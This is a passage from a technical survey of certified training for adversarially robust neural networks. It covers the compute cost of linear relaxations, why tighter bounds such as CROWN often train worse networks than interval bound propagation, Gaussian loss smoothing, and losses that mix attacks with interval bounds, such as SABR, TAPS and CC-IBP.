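Wong and Kolter introduced their relaxation in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), which describes the computation as a few passes through the network with a larger batch. But the batch grows with the number of input values and unstable neurons, so the total computation grows quadratically with the size of the network. The paper calls the method completely infeasible for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

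About six months later, Wong and colleagues reduced the computation from quadratic to linear by estimating the bounds. Most of the computation for each bound goes into a sum of absolute coefficients. For example, the first neuron in the two-neuron network has the input x1 + 0.8·x2, whose highest value in the box is |1| + |0.8| = 1.8. Computing such a sum exactly requires every coefficient.

The estimate relies on a property of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If c1 and c2 are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then c1 + 0.8·c2 also has a Cauchy distribution, with a scale of exactly 1.8. The median of its absolute value equals that scale. So the procedure is:

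1. Draw r random vectors of Cauchy numbers.
2. Pass them through the linear relaxation in place of the individual inputs.
3. For each neuron, take the median of the r absolute results as an estimate of the sum.

A variant of this handles the terms from unstable neurons. The number of vectors no longer depends on layer width, and gradients only have to flow through the entries that supplied the medians. With r = 10, Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network in under a minute per epoch with less than 700 megabytes of memory. The exact method needed gigabytes of memory and hours of training for the same architecture.

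But an estimate can fall below the true sum, so the training loss is no longer a sound upper bound. The standard formula for the error of a median gives a typical error of around 20% with 50 projections and 50% with ten. The certificates remain valid because the final test computes the bounds exactly, which is feasible without gradients. The noise also raised certified error only slightly. At radius 0.1, it was 4.48% for the network trained on exact bounds and 4.99% for the one trained with 50 projections.

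Even with projections, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, because each layer adds its own random vectors, which have to pass through all the later layers. On CIFAR-10 with 50 projections, an epoch took 48 seconds for a network with 6,244 hidden neurons, 466 seconds for one with 62,464, and 1,685 seconds for a residual network with 107,496. Training the residual network for 160 epochs at that speed would take about three days.

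Zhang and colleagues timed the method against IBP and CROWN-IBP on several networks, again with 50 projections. These are the total training times for a very small MNIST network and a much larger one on a single graphics card:

| Training | Very small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 245 s | 1,032 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 371 s | 3,649 s |
| Linear relaxation with projections | 1,708 s | 160,794 s |

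With IBP, the larger network took four times as long to train as the small one, and with the projected relaxation it took 94 times as long. Training the larger network took 17 minutes with IBP, an hour with CROWN-IBP and 45 hours with the projected relaxation. The projected relaxation also needed so much memory that Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the batch size for some networks. Gowal and colleagues could not run this relaxation on their largest network, which had 230,000 hidden neurons.

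CROWN-IBP's times are lower partly because its schedule drops the linear bound once ε reaches its target. Keeping that bound until the end, as in CROWN-IBP (R), would take longer.

### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP still back-substitutes once for each wrong class, which is nine times for CIFAR-10, 199 for TinyImageNet and 999 for ImageNet. Xu and colleagues reduced this to one back-substitution with loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's output and bounds it directly.

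Cross-entropy is the logarithm of S = 1 + Σ e^vᵢ, so an upper bound on S gives an upper bound on the loss. If intervals show that a margin v lies between l and u, the straight line joining the ends of the exponential curve never falls below it:

> e^v ≤ e^l + (v − l)·(e^u − e^l)/(u − l)

These lines sum to one linear function of the margins. A single back-substitution then bounds that function in terms of the input, however many classes there are.

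In the two-neuron network, interval bounds place v between −2.5 and 1.1, and back-substitution lowers the upper bound to 0.3. The straight line that replaces e^v reaches 2.35 at v = 0.3, so the fused bound on the loss is ln 3.35, or 1.21. The bound is 1.387 with intervals alone and 0.854 with CROWN-IBP without fusion. With only one wrong class, fusion saves no computation, and it loosens the bound by replacing the exponential with a straight line.

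With many classes, fusion is not only faster but can also give a tighter bound, because it evaluates all the classes at the same input, whereas the ordinary certified loss can combine a different worst input for each wrong class. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser than the one obtained by putting interval margins directly into the loss. This guarantee doesn't extend to separately back-substituted margins, for which the small network is a counterexample.

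They measured the savings on four graphics cards, with batches of 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for TinyImageNet. These are the results for a seven-layer convolutional network:

| Training | CIFAR-10, per epoch | Memory | TinyImageNet, per epoch | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9 s | 4.4 GB | 56.7 s | 4.2 GB |
| IBP | 22.2 s | 7.1 GB | 112.1 s | 7.1 GB |
| CROWN-IBP without fusion | 56.1 s | 20.5 GB | out of memory | – |
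| CROWN-IBP with fusion | 33.4 s | 10.3 GB | 163.3 s | 10.6 GB |

With fusion, CROWN-IBP took about three times as long as ordinary training on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, even though TinyImageNet has 20 times as many classes. Without fusion, two of the three larger architectures tested ran out of memory even on CIFAR-10. Fusion also made it possible to train on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, although the resulting network had a certified accuracy of only 8.7% at radius 1/255.

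These times show that some linear relaxations, as well as intervals, are fast enough for training. Such a relaxation can take less than twice as long as IBP, and often less time than a multi-step attack. If these relaxations train worse networks, the cause must be something other than computing time.

### Solvers that remain outside

Tighter methods are a different matter, because they solve an optimisation problem for each bound instead of making a fixed number of passes.

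A linear programme can use both lower edges of the triangle around each unstable neuron, but it has to be solved separately for each wrong class of each training image. Over 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, that is 72 million programmes. Solving them one after another at a tenth of a second each would take 83 days, not counting any programmes used to tighten the hidden-layer bounds. Wong and Kolter avoided the solver by using a feasible dual solution that takes only a backward pass to compute.

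Semidefinite programmes also model how pairs of neurons vary together. Their central variable is a matrix with an entry for each pair, so 10,000 neurons require 100 million entries. Raghunathan and colleagues (2018) did train a network by minimising a semidefinite bound through its dual, but Wong and colleagues note that none of the certified training methods of that time scaled to networks of realistic size. A more recent attempt by Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024) was limited to synthetic toy data, according to Mao and colleagues, and dealt with ℓ2 balls instead of boxes.

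Mixed-integer solvers give exact answers, but Gowal and colleagues used theirs only on trained networks. If every bound in a CIFAR-10 training run took the full ten minutes they allowed per image, the run would last about 150 years. They describe a faster alternative by Xiao and colleagues, who penalize unstable neurons during training to make verification easier and run the solver only at the end.

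Branch and bound has a more flexible running time, because it can stop after any number of splits and still give a valid bound. Splitting three neurons gives eight cases. If each case takes 4T, as in CROWN-IBP with fusion, the total is 32T, not much more than the estimated 25T for PGD with 24 steps. Memory use needn't grow, because only the case with the highest loss bound determines the gradient. A few splits per image are feasible, but with hundreds of unstable neurons, three splits would probably tighten the bound very little, and ten splits give 1,024 cases.

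### Branching over a small input space

Splitting is much more useful when the input has few dimensions, as it often does in control, where the input might be a machine's position and speed. Halving the range of each of six such variables gives 64 smaller boxes, while doing the same for a CIFAR-10 image gives 2^3072. A controller also has one region to cover, whereas an image classifier needs a separate box around every training image.

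*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier, describes certified training with this kind of branching. If the required property can't be proved from the bound on some part of the region, even with training, the procedure splits that part and bounds each piece separately. On a quadrotor task, the model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples, the control equivalent of adversarial training. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar partition for systems with random disturbances. It shows that a valid solution's training loss approaches zero as the partition becomes finer, provided the bounds also tighten, so loose bounds stop penalising a correct solution once the pieces are small enough.

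Some recent work on controllers takes a different approach. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains with bound propagation because exact verification can be hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains against attacks and runs α,β-CROWN only after fixing the weights.

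Newer methods for image networks also use semidefinite-type constraints, in a form that takes less computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses them to limit a network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. It reports over 80% less training time on CIFAR-10 than an earlier method, LipDiff, and includes experiments on ImageNet. But a single constant for the whole input space is much less detailed than a bound for each image. Such constants are also usually based on straight-line distance, and the corner of a box with 3,072 dimensions is about 55 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. A constant that certifies a useful ball can therefore still be too large to certify a box of the same radius.

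## Why tighter relaxations often train worse networks

Full CROWN takes too much computation to use in training large image classifiers. But even a network small enough to train on CROWN's bounds often ends up with fewer certificates than the same network trained on intervals, although CROWN usually gives much tighter bounds on an ordinary network. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. These results suggest that gradient descent also has trouble with the losses that tighter relaxations produce.

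### Five relaxations on the same networks

Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with five relaxations on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. To rank the relaxations by tightness, they applied each one to an ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of test images it certified at each radius, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a tighter relaxation.

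| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional, 0.3 | MNIST, dense, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | out of memory |

On the convolutional MNIST network, the ranking by certified accuracy is almost the reverse of the ranking by tightness. Memory was part of the problem on CIFAR-10, where CROWN needed too much to train even a four-layer network. But the other three linear relaxations fit in memory and still finished 5 to 9 points behind IBP.

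A tighter relaxation, CROWN-IBP (R), beat IBP in one of the main comparisons, certifying 41.1% against 40.4% on a dense FashionMNIST network. This lead means little, because ten IBP runs with different random seeds ranged from 38.8% to 45.0%. IBP's win on the dense MNIST network is just as uncertain. Its 74.0% is the best of ten runs that averaged 70.7%, while the 70.5% for CROWN-IBP (R) comes from a single run. The convolutional result is much more reliable, because even the worst of ten IBP runs reached 85.0%.

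Certifying a network with the same relaxation used to train it might miss robustness that a better certifier could prove. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, avoided this problem by running a complete verifier on every network. On a small three-layer MNIST network at radius 0.3, the verifier certified 77.23% of images after IBP training and 66.69% after training on DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. Attacks succeeded on practically every image that the verifier couldn't certify, so the DeepPoly-trained network really was less robust.

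The paradox depends heavily on the radius. On the dense MNIST network at radius 0.1, DeepZ certified 92.5%, CROWN 91.6% and IBP 89.5%. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the paradox rarely appears at such small radii. They used large radii in their main experiments because the differences are clearest there.

### What a perfect optimiser would do

Suppose one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, so that on any network it certifies every image the looser one does. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best certified accuracy achievable with the tighter relaxation is at least as high as with the looser one. They take the best weights for the looser relaxation and certify the same network with the tighter one, which certifies at least the same images.

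This theorem applies to hBox and IBP, and the experiments demonstrate it directly. hBox certifies 86.8% of the test images on the convolutional network trained with IBP, but only 83.7% on the one trained with hBox, so hBox training failed to find better weights that existed. The learning rate also mattered more than it would for a perfect optimiser. Halving it raised the hBox result to 85.9% and left IBP's almost unchanged, at 86.6%.

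The theorem doesn't cover CROWN or DeepZ, because neither is tighter than intervals on every network. The argument that optimisation also limits these relaxations therefore relies on examining their losses.

### Jumps in the bound

Jovanović and colleagues build a minimal example from one neuron with one trainable number, w:

> y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1

For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible value of y is 1, because x = −1 leaves the neuron off. The neuron's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. If w is zero or less, CROWN uses the constant 0 as its lower line, and the lower bound on y is 1. If w is above zero, it uses the line z, and the lower bound is 1 + (w − 1) = w.

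| w | Interval lower bound | DeepZ lower bound | CROWN lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As w passes zero, CROWN's bound drops from 1 to almost 0, although the neuron's behaviour barely changes. The bound's slope is 0 on one side of the drop and 1 on the other. Neither slope reflects the drop, so a gradient step can cross it and make the loss much worse.

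The two-neuron network from earlier sections also has such a jump. Both neurons are exactly at CROWN's switching point, where its upper bound on h1 − h2 is 1.8. Adding a tiny positive constant to the input of h2 makes CROWN switch to the other lower line for h2, and the bound rises to about 2.6.

hBox has jumps for a different reason: its constant bounds give way to the exact linear formula at the moment a neuron becomes stable. If an output subtracts two identical neurons, its true value is always 0, but in another of Jovanović and colleagues' examples the hBox lower bound falls towards −2 as w approaches 1, then jumps to 0. IBP and DeepZ have no jumps. As a neuron approaches stability, DeepZ's two lines gradually merge into the exact formula.

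These jumps also appear in a five-layer MNIST network, but it is harder to show how much they harm training. Jovanović and colleagues plot a case in which gradient descent on CROWN's bound crosses a jump and ends with a worse bound than IBP. They chose the clearest case from several random networks, so it shows only that this can happen.

### Bounds that bend

Jovanović and colleagues' other explanation is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the first layer's weights. With intervals, each bound is a weighted sum of bounds from the previous layer, so as the first-layer weights move in a fixed direction, the final bound changes linearly except for a bend wherever a ReLU's bound crosses zero. DeepZ and CROWN instead multiply by the slope λ = u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on the weights. Even in the one-neuron example, DeepZ's lower bound is quadratic, (1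 + w²)/2. Later layers combine many such terms into a ratio of two polynomials.

The degree of these polynomials is at most

> 2·3^B·M^(B+1),

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of ReLU layers after the first. With four ReLU layers of 400 neurons, this is about 1.4 trillion for DeepZ and CROWN. The corresponding limit is about 51 billion for CROWN-IBP (R), and 1 for IBP and hBox. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. They can also be almost straight over the distance of a training step, however, and the formula ignores the polynomials' coefficients, so these enormous numbers are weaker evidence than they look.

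Knowing which defects a relaxation has is not enough to predict its results. CROWN-IBP (R) has both jumps and high sensitivity, while DeepZ has only high sensitivity, yet CROWN-IBP (R) did better in all six main comparisons. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the degree of sensitivity matters, since it is much lower for CROWN-IBP (R).

### An explanation based on smoothness

*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) had already offered an explanation that doesn't need jumps. A linear relaxation gives an upper bound of the form p·x + q, where the coefficients p depend on the weights. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much the gradient of the loss can change from one training step to the next. Part of this limit depends on how strongly p responds to the weights and how quickly that response changes.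 IBP uses only constants, so p is always zero and this part vanishes. The gradient then tends to stay accurate for longer.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a target radius of 8/255. At the start, tighter relaxations had lower training losses, as expected: 1.64 for IBP, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP (R) and 0.85 for Wong and Kolter's relaxation. By the time ε reached its target, IBP had the lowest loss. Since these are training losses, the linear relaxations had trouble fitting the training data, not just generalising. Their losses also varied much more than IBP's along the gradient direction while ε was rising.

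This suggests a reason why the radius matters. Lee and colleagues argue that a tight relaxation finds weights that suit the tiny box at the start of training, then can't move far enough from them as the box grows. Their certified accuracies for a small CIFAR-10 network fit this pattern:

| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP (R) | Wong and Kolter's relaxation | Lee and colleagues' relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
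| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
| 6/255 | 31.21% | 28.96% | 30.97% | 33.10% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

Jovanović and colleagues object that the proof assumes a degree of smoothness that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) lack because of their jumps. This criticism of the theorem is fair, but it doesn't affect the measurements. The two explanations also overlap considerably, since a jump is an extreme case of a loss that changes abruptly.

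### Attempts to repair the relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues tried to remove the jumps and curvature by changing the lines above and below each ReLU. They generated many modified relaxations and trained two MNIST networks on them, but none beat IBP, and fixing one defect usually created another. For example, always using z as CROWN's lower line removes the switch between two lines but creates a new jump where a neuron turns off. Using z for neurons that are off as well removes that jump but makes the bounds extremely loose.

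They also tried to vary the jumps while holding tightness roughly constant. One modified version of IBP widens every interval by a constant ω at each end before each ReLU. Another widens each end by an amount between 0 and ω that follows a sawtooth pattern, so its bounds are tighter but jump whenever a tooth ends. With ω = 1, the constant version certified 80.0% of MNIST test images. The sawtooth version certified 81.8% with one tooth per unit and 57.0% with 1,000 teeth per unit. The benefit of tighter bounds therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from very many.

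Even this experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of jumps. Between jumps, the sawtooth multiplies the gradient by 1 + ωF at each ReLU layer, where F is the number of teeth per unit. That factor is 2 for the mildest version and 1,001 for the most jagged, so oversized gradients may explain part of the collapse. Jovanović and colleagues say that the exact effect of each property is hard to measure and can differ between datasets and networks.

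Lee and colleagues had more success with their own relaxation. Networks trained with it beat their IBP networks in all 12 reported combinations of dataset, network and radius. The relaxation uses intervals for the hidden layers, as CROWN-IBP does. For the final bound, it starts each unstable neuron's lower slope α at a random value between 0 and 1, then takes one large gradient step to lower the loss bound. Most slopes end at 0, which makes p change less as the weights change.

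Choosing α this way has another advantage over CROWN's rule. If α always gave the lowest final bound, switching from one α to another would never make the bound jump, because both would give the same bound at the moment of switching. One gradient step only approximates this minimum.

So a relaxation can be tighter than IBP and still train well, even though the modifications failed. How much the tighter relaxation helps is less certain. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255, Lee and colleagues' relaxation certified 31.56% and their IBP baseline 29.14%, but Shi and colleagues later reached 34.42% on CNN7 with their improved version of IBP.

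### Averaging the loss over nearby weights

Balauca and colleagues leave the relaxation alone and change the loss that training sees. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights θ with its average over randomly perturbed weights:

> L_σ(θ) = E[ L(θ + noise) ], where the noise is normal with standard deviation σ

Unless the original loss grows extremely fast, the smoothed loss provably has no jumps and has derivatives of every order. Smoothing also makes local minima shallower, so narrow ones can disappear.

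To see how this works, treat CROWN's bound in the one-neuron example as a loss to be lowered. The lowest values are just above w = 0. From w = 0.5, ordinary gradient descent reduces w until it crosses zero, where the loss jumps to 1 and the slope is 0, so it stays there. With smoothing, the slope becomes

> Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a draw below a given value. The last term comes from the jump. For σ = 0.1, the slope at w = 0 is 0.5 − 3.99 = −3.49, which pushes w back up. Gradient descent can now settle at about w = 0.17, where the original loss is 0.17.

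The noise level σ has to be chosen carefully. On a small convolutional network, Balauca and colleagues found that σ = 0.000001 barely changed the loss, 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely along the direction they plotted.

No one can compute the average exactly for a real network, so they estimate its gradient in two ways:

- PGPE, the gradient-free version, adds a random change to the weights, subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses. It repeats this for 128 pairs and combines the changes in proportion to the differences in loss. It can detect jumps, and it works with bounds that have no usable gradient. But 128 pairs explore at most 128 directions, and even their small MNIST network has about 5,200 weights.
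- RGS, the gradient-based version, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights. It takes only about twice as long as training without smoothing. In the one-neuron example, however, it estimates only Φ(w/σ) and misses the term from the jump, so it would still push w over the edge.

These are the certified accuracies from the complete verifier, with the number of weights in brackets. IBP and plain CROWN use ordinary gradients.

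| Network and task | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with PGPE | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3-tiny (1,100), MNIST 0.1 | 82.46% | 68.47% | 85.00% | 82.66% |
| CNN3 (5,200), MNIST 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |
| CNN3 (6,800), CIFAR-10 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% | 41.14% |
| CNN5 (166,000), MNIST 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | – | 97.15% |
| CNN5 (281,000), CIFAR-10 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | – | 54.91% |
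| CNN5 (1.17 million), TinyImageNet 1/255 | 13.92% | – | – | 19.73% |
| CNN3, MNIST 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% | – |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% | – |
| CNN5, MNIST 0.3 | 87.71% | – | – | 87.04% |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10 8/255 | 29.12% | – | – | 25.25% |

At small radii, CROWN with smoothing beat IBP on every network. It also beat the mixture of attack and interval losses on the same architecture, with 59.34% against 56.36% on a wider CNN5 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. PGPE also made it possible to train on α-CROWN, a verifier's bound that adjusts the lower slopes for each input. Training on this bound raised the result on the smallest network slightly, to 85.15%.

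Smoothing doesn't explain all of the improvement. On CNN5 for CIFAR-10, plain CROWN was already almost eight points ahead of IBP, and smoothing added less than two. RGS also did better than PGPE on both CNN3 tasks, although it can't detect jumps. This suggests that narrow local minima and noisy gradients may matter more than jumps in these networks, or that PGPE's poor gradient estimates cancel out its advantage.

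IBP stayed ahead at large radii. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large boxes need the stronger regularisation that intervals provide, because unstable neurons make verification harder. Their CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 doesn't fit this explanation well. The smoothed CROWN network had 25.93% accuracy under attack, less than a point above its certified accuracy, so difficult verification can't explain its four-point deficit to IBP. Certified accuracy rose to 29.25% when they started from IBP-trained weights and continued with smoothed CROWN. The same training loss produced a much better network from a different starting point, which again suggests an optimisation problem, although the extra training may also have helped.

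### Which obstacle matters at which size

For networks with a few thousand weights, optimisation is the main obstacle. Full CROWN is computationally feasible at this size, but training on it with plain gradient descent often produces worse networks than IBP. Smoothing solves this problem at small radii but not at large ones. It can also require a lot of compute even for small networks. At the reported speed, 150 epochs of PGPE with CROWN on the small MNIST network take 540 GPU-hours.

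Between about 100,000 and a million weights, both obstacles matter. At small radii, CROWN can match or beat IBP even without smoothing, so the main question is whether the gain is worth the computation. Training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 with CROWN and RGS takes about 350 GPU-hours for 160 epochs, while IBP takes one hour on the same type of card. At large radii, smoothed CROWN still trains a worse network than IBP unless it starts from IBP weights, so more computation alone doesn't help.

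The compute required by full CROWN is the main obstacle to using it on networks with over ten million weights, such as CNN7. Balauca and colleagues call training at this size infeasible. Smoothing is a minor part of the problem, since RGS only doubles the compute. With a fixed compute budget, it is better to train a larger network with bounds that are faster to compute. In CTBENCH, training CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the mixed loss took about ten hours. Its certified accuracy was several points higher than that of the wider CNN5 after about 700 GPU-hours of smoothed CROWN training.

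As of 2026, the leading certified training methods still rely on IBP, according to Kaulen and colleagues. De Palma describes IBP as the method of choice for training bounds because it is easier to optimise, with tighter relaxations reserved for verification. For CNN7, this explanation is partly extrapolated from smaller networks. CROWN-IBP runs at that size, but training on full CROWN bounds still takes too much compute. We therefore can't tell whether optimisation would hold CROWN back on CNN7 at small radii, where it already beats IBP on CNN5.

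## Combining attacks and bounds in one loss

The interval-based methods that now lead the field also use attacks. They aim for a training loss between the adversarial loss and the interval loss, and most have a setting that moves it closer to one or the other.

### COLT and IBP-R

COLT, which Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev introduced in 2020, moves the attack from the input into the hidden layers. Training runs in stages:

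1. Train the whole network on ordinary attacks.
2. Freeze the first layer. Use DeepZ to compute a region containing every output this layer can produce for the allowed inputs.
3. Search that region for the hidden values with the highest loss, and train the remaining layers on them.
4. Freeze the next layer and repeat.

In the two-neuron network, the DeepZ region after the hidden layer lets h1 + h2 reach 2.8, although the true maximum is 2. The attack can therefore find hidden values that no input produces. Training on these values makes the later layers tolerate some of the errors a verifier will make. But once a layer is frozen, training can no longer adjust it to make the region smaller.

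IBP-R (2022) keeps the attack at the input and adds a penalty for unstable neurons:

> L = loss at an attacked input + λ · (area of the ReLU triangles)

When interval bounds place a neuron's input between a negative l and a positive u, the triangle has area ½·|l|·u. This area is 1.62 for each neuron in the small network and zero for a stable neuron. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reports that for CIFAR-10 at a target radius of 2/255, IBP-R computes both the attack and the penalty at 4.2/255.

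COLT and IBP-R work well only at small radii. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) reports that COLT certified 60.5% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 52.9% for IBP, but only 27.5% at 8/255, compared with 35.0% for IBP. IBP-R did slightly better than COLT at both radii but showed the same pattern. Both methods rely on a strong verifier to make up for loose bounds, and this is much harder when the box is large.

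### SABR: intervals on a small box

Müller and colleagues' own method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), applies intervals to a small part of the allowed box:

1. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1, and give the small box a radius of λε.
2. Run PGD over the full box.
3. Centre the small box on the attacked point. If it sticks out of the full box, move it inwards until it fits.
4. Propagate intervals from the small box and put the resulting margin bounds into the cross-entropy loss.

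In the two-neuron network, suppose the attack ends at (1, 0) and λ is 0.1. The small box's centre moves to (0.9, 0), so the box covers x1 from 0.8 to 1 and x2 from −0.1 to 0.1. Each neuron's input is at most 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.08 = 1.08, which gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2.16. The true maximum is 2, and the full interval bound is 3.6. The loss is 0.538, compared with 0.474 for the true worst case.

If the weight on x2 is a, the SABR bound on h1 + h2 is 2 + 2aλ. Its derivative with respect to a is 2λ, so at λ = 0.1 the gradient that drives a down is a tenth as large as with full intervals. Setting λ to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP.

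In deeper networks, shrinking the box reduces the interval error more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues prove this for a ReLU layer whose inputs are more often negative than positive, which is typical of trained networks. A very narrow interval passes only through neurons that are on. A wider one also makes some neurons that were off unstable, so they pass on width too.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR training with λ = 0.05 left 35.9% of neurons active at individual inputs, compared with 26.2% after IBP training and 36.5% after PGD training. Under interval bounds, 3.7% of neurons in the SABR network counted as unstable, compared with 1.2% in the IBP network and 65.5% in the PGD network. The PGD figure probably overstates the true share, because interval bounds are so loose on PGD-trained networks. SABR kept almost as many neurons active as PGD training but left far fewer unstable neurons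 for a verifier to split.

Müller and colleagues also compared the gradient of each training loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss on unchanged images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP. SABR's updates therefore conflict less with accuracy on unchanged images.

### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

TAPS divides the network instead of the box. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, designed it so that the errors of the intervals, which are too high, partly cancel the errors of the attack, which are too low. One training step works as follows:

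1. Propagate intervals through the first layers to get a box of hidden values.
2. For each wrong class, run PGD inside that box to find the hidden values with the highest margin.
3. Put these margins into the cross-entropy loss, as IBP does with its bounds.
4. Update the weights on both sides of the split together.

Step 2 needs a separate attack for each wrong class because the worst point can differ between classes. A single attack on the cross-entropy loss may end at a point where every margin is negative, even though one margin is positive elsewhere in the hidden box.

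Step 4 needs a rule for how the attacked hidden point moves when the hidden box changes. COLT avoids this question by freezing the earlier layers. TAPS answers it with a gradient connector. For an attacked value z in a hidden interval from l to u, the connector sets

> ∂z/∂l = max(0, 1 − (z − l)/(c·(u − l))), with c = 0.5,

and uses the mirror image of this formula for u. Take an interval from 0 to 1.8. If z is 1.8, the upper bound receives the full gradient and the lower bound receives none. If z is 0.45, the lower bound receives half the gradient. If z is exactly in the middle, neither bound receives any.

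A simpler rule would pass the gradient only when z lies exactly on an edge. But attacked hidden points often lie inside the box, so the first layers would receive few gradients. The gradient would also vanish abruptly if the edge moved slightly past z.

TAPS does not improve on IBP in the two-neuron network because the entire error arises before the split. Interval bounds allow each hidden neuron to reach 1.8, and an attack on the remaining layer then finds 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6. In a deeper network, the attack avoids the interval errors that would have built up after the split, and with an earlier split the attack covers more of the network.

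The full training loss is the product of the TAPS loss and the IBP loss. By the product rule, each loss's gradient is weighted by the value of the other loss. If the IBP loss is 10 and the TAPS loss is 0.5, the TAPS gradient gets 20 times as much weight as the IBP gradient. Images with very loose bounds therefore train the network mainly through the TAPS loss, as Mao and colleagues intended when they chose to use the IBP loss for easier images.

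### Three ways to mix the two losses

De Palma and colleagues proposed simpler combinations that leave both the box and the network whole. Let v_adv be the margins at an attacked input, v̄ their interval bounds, and L(v) the cross-entropy loss for margins v. The weight on the bound is α, between 0 and 1:

> CC-IBP: L( (1 − α)·v_adv + α·v̄ )
>
> MTL-IBP: (1 − α)·L(v_adv) + α·L(v̄)
>
> Exp-IBP: L(v_adv)^(1 − α) · L(v̄)^α

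CC-IBP (for "convex combination") mixes the margins. MTL-IBP mixes the losses, treating attacks and bounds as two tasks in multi-task learning. Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which puts α in the exponents.

Suppose an attack on the two-neuron network finds the true worst margin, −0.5, and the interval bound is 1.1. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP uses their average, 0.3, as the margin. The table also shows a case with α = 0.01 and an interval bound of 100, which is more like the very loose bounds of a deep network.

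| Loss | Bound 1.1, α = 0.5 | Bound 100, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.811 | 0.500 |
| CC-IBP | 0.854 | 0.977 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.931 | 1.469 |
| Interval bound only | 1.387 | 100 |

A weight of 1% can therefore have a large effect. In the second case, the bound contributes 1.0 of MTL-IBP's total loss of 1.469. In CC-IBP, a safe margin under attack offsets part of the bound. Exp-IBP depends on the interval loss only through its logarithm, so it needs a larger α for a similar effect.

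De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it meets these conditions:

- For every α from 0 to 1, the loss lies between the adversarial loss and the loss from the certifier's bounds.
- It changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises.
- It equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the certifier's loss at α = 1.

All three mixtures meet this definition, and so does SABR if λ takes the role of α. TAPS doesn't, because its split can move only by whole layers.

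The definition rests on the hypothesis that being able to set the balance freely matters more than the particular formula. To test it, De Palma and colleagues tuned three of these losses in the same way on held-out CIFAR-10 images. At 2/255, certified accuracy on the test images was 63.70% for CC-IBP and 63.33% for both MTL-IBP and SABR, and their natural accuracies were within 0.7 points of one another. This suggests that the formula matters little, although it doesn't prove that a good loss has to be expressive.

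The rest of the training procedure can matter more. Fan and Li tried the MTL-IBP formula with α = 0.5 in 2021, inside a stage-by-stage procedure like COLT's. Using interval bounds, they could certify only 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.61% with the same α, and they attribute the difference partly to the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues.

### Valid certificates from an unsound loss

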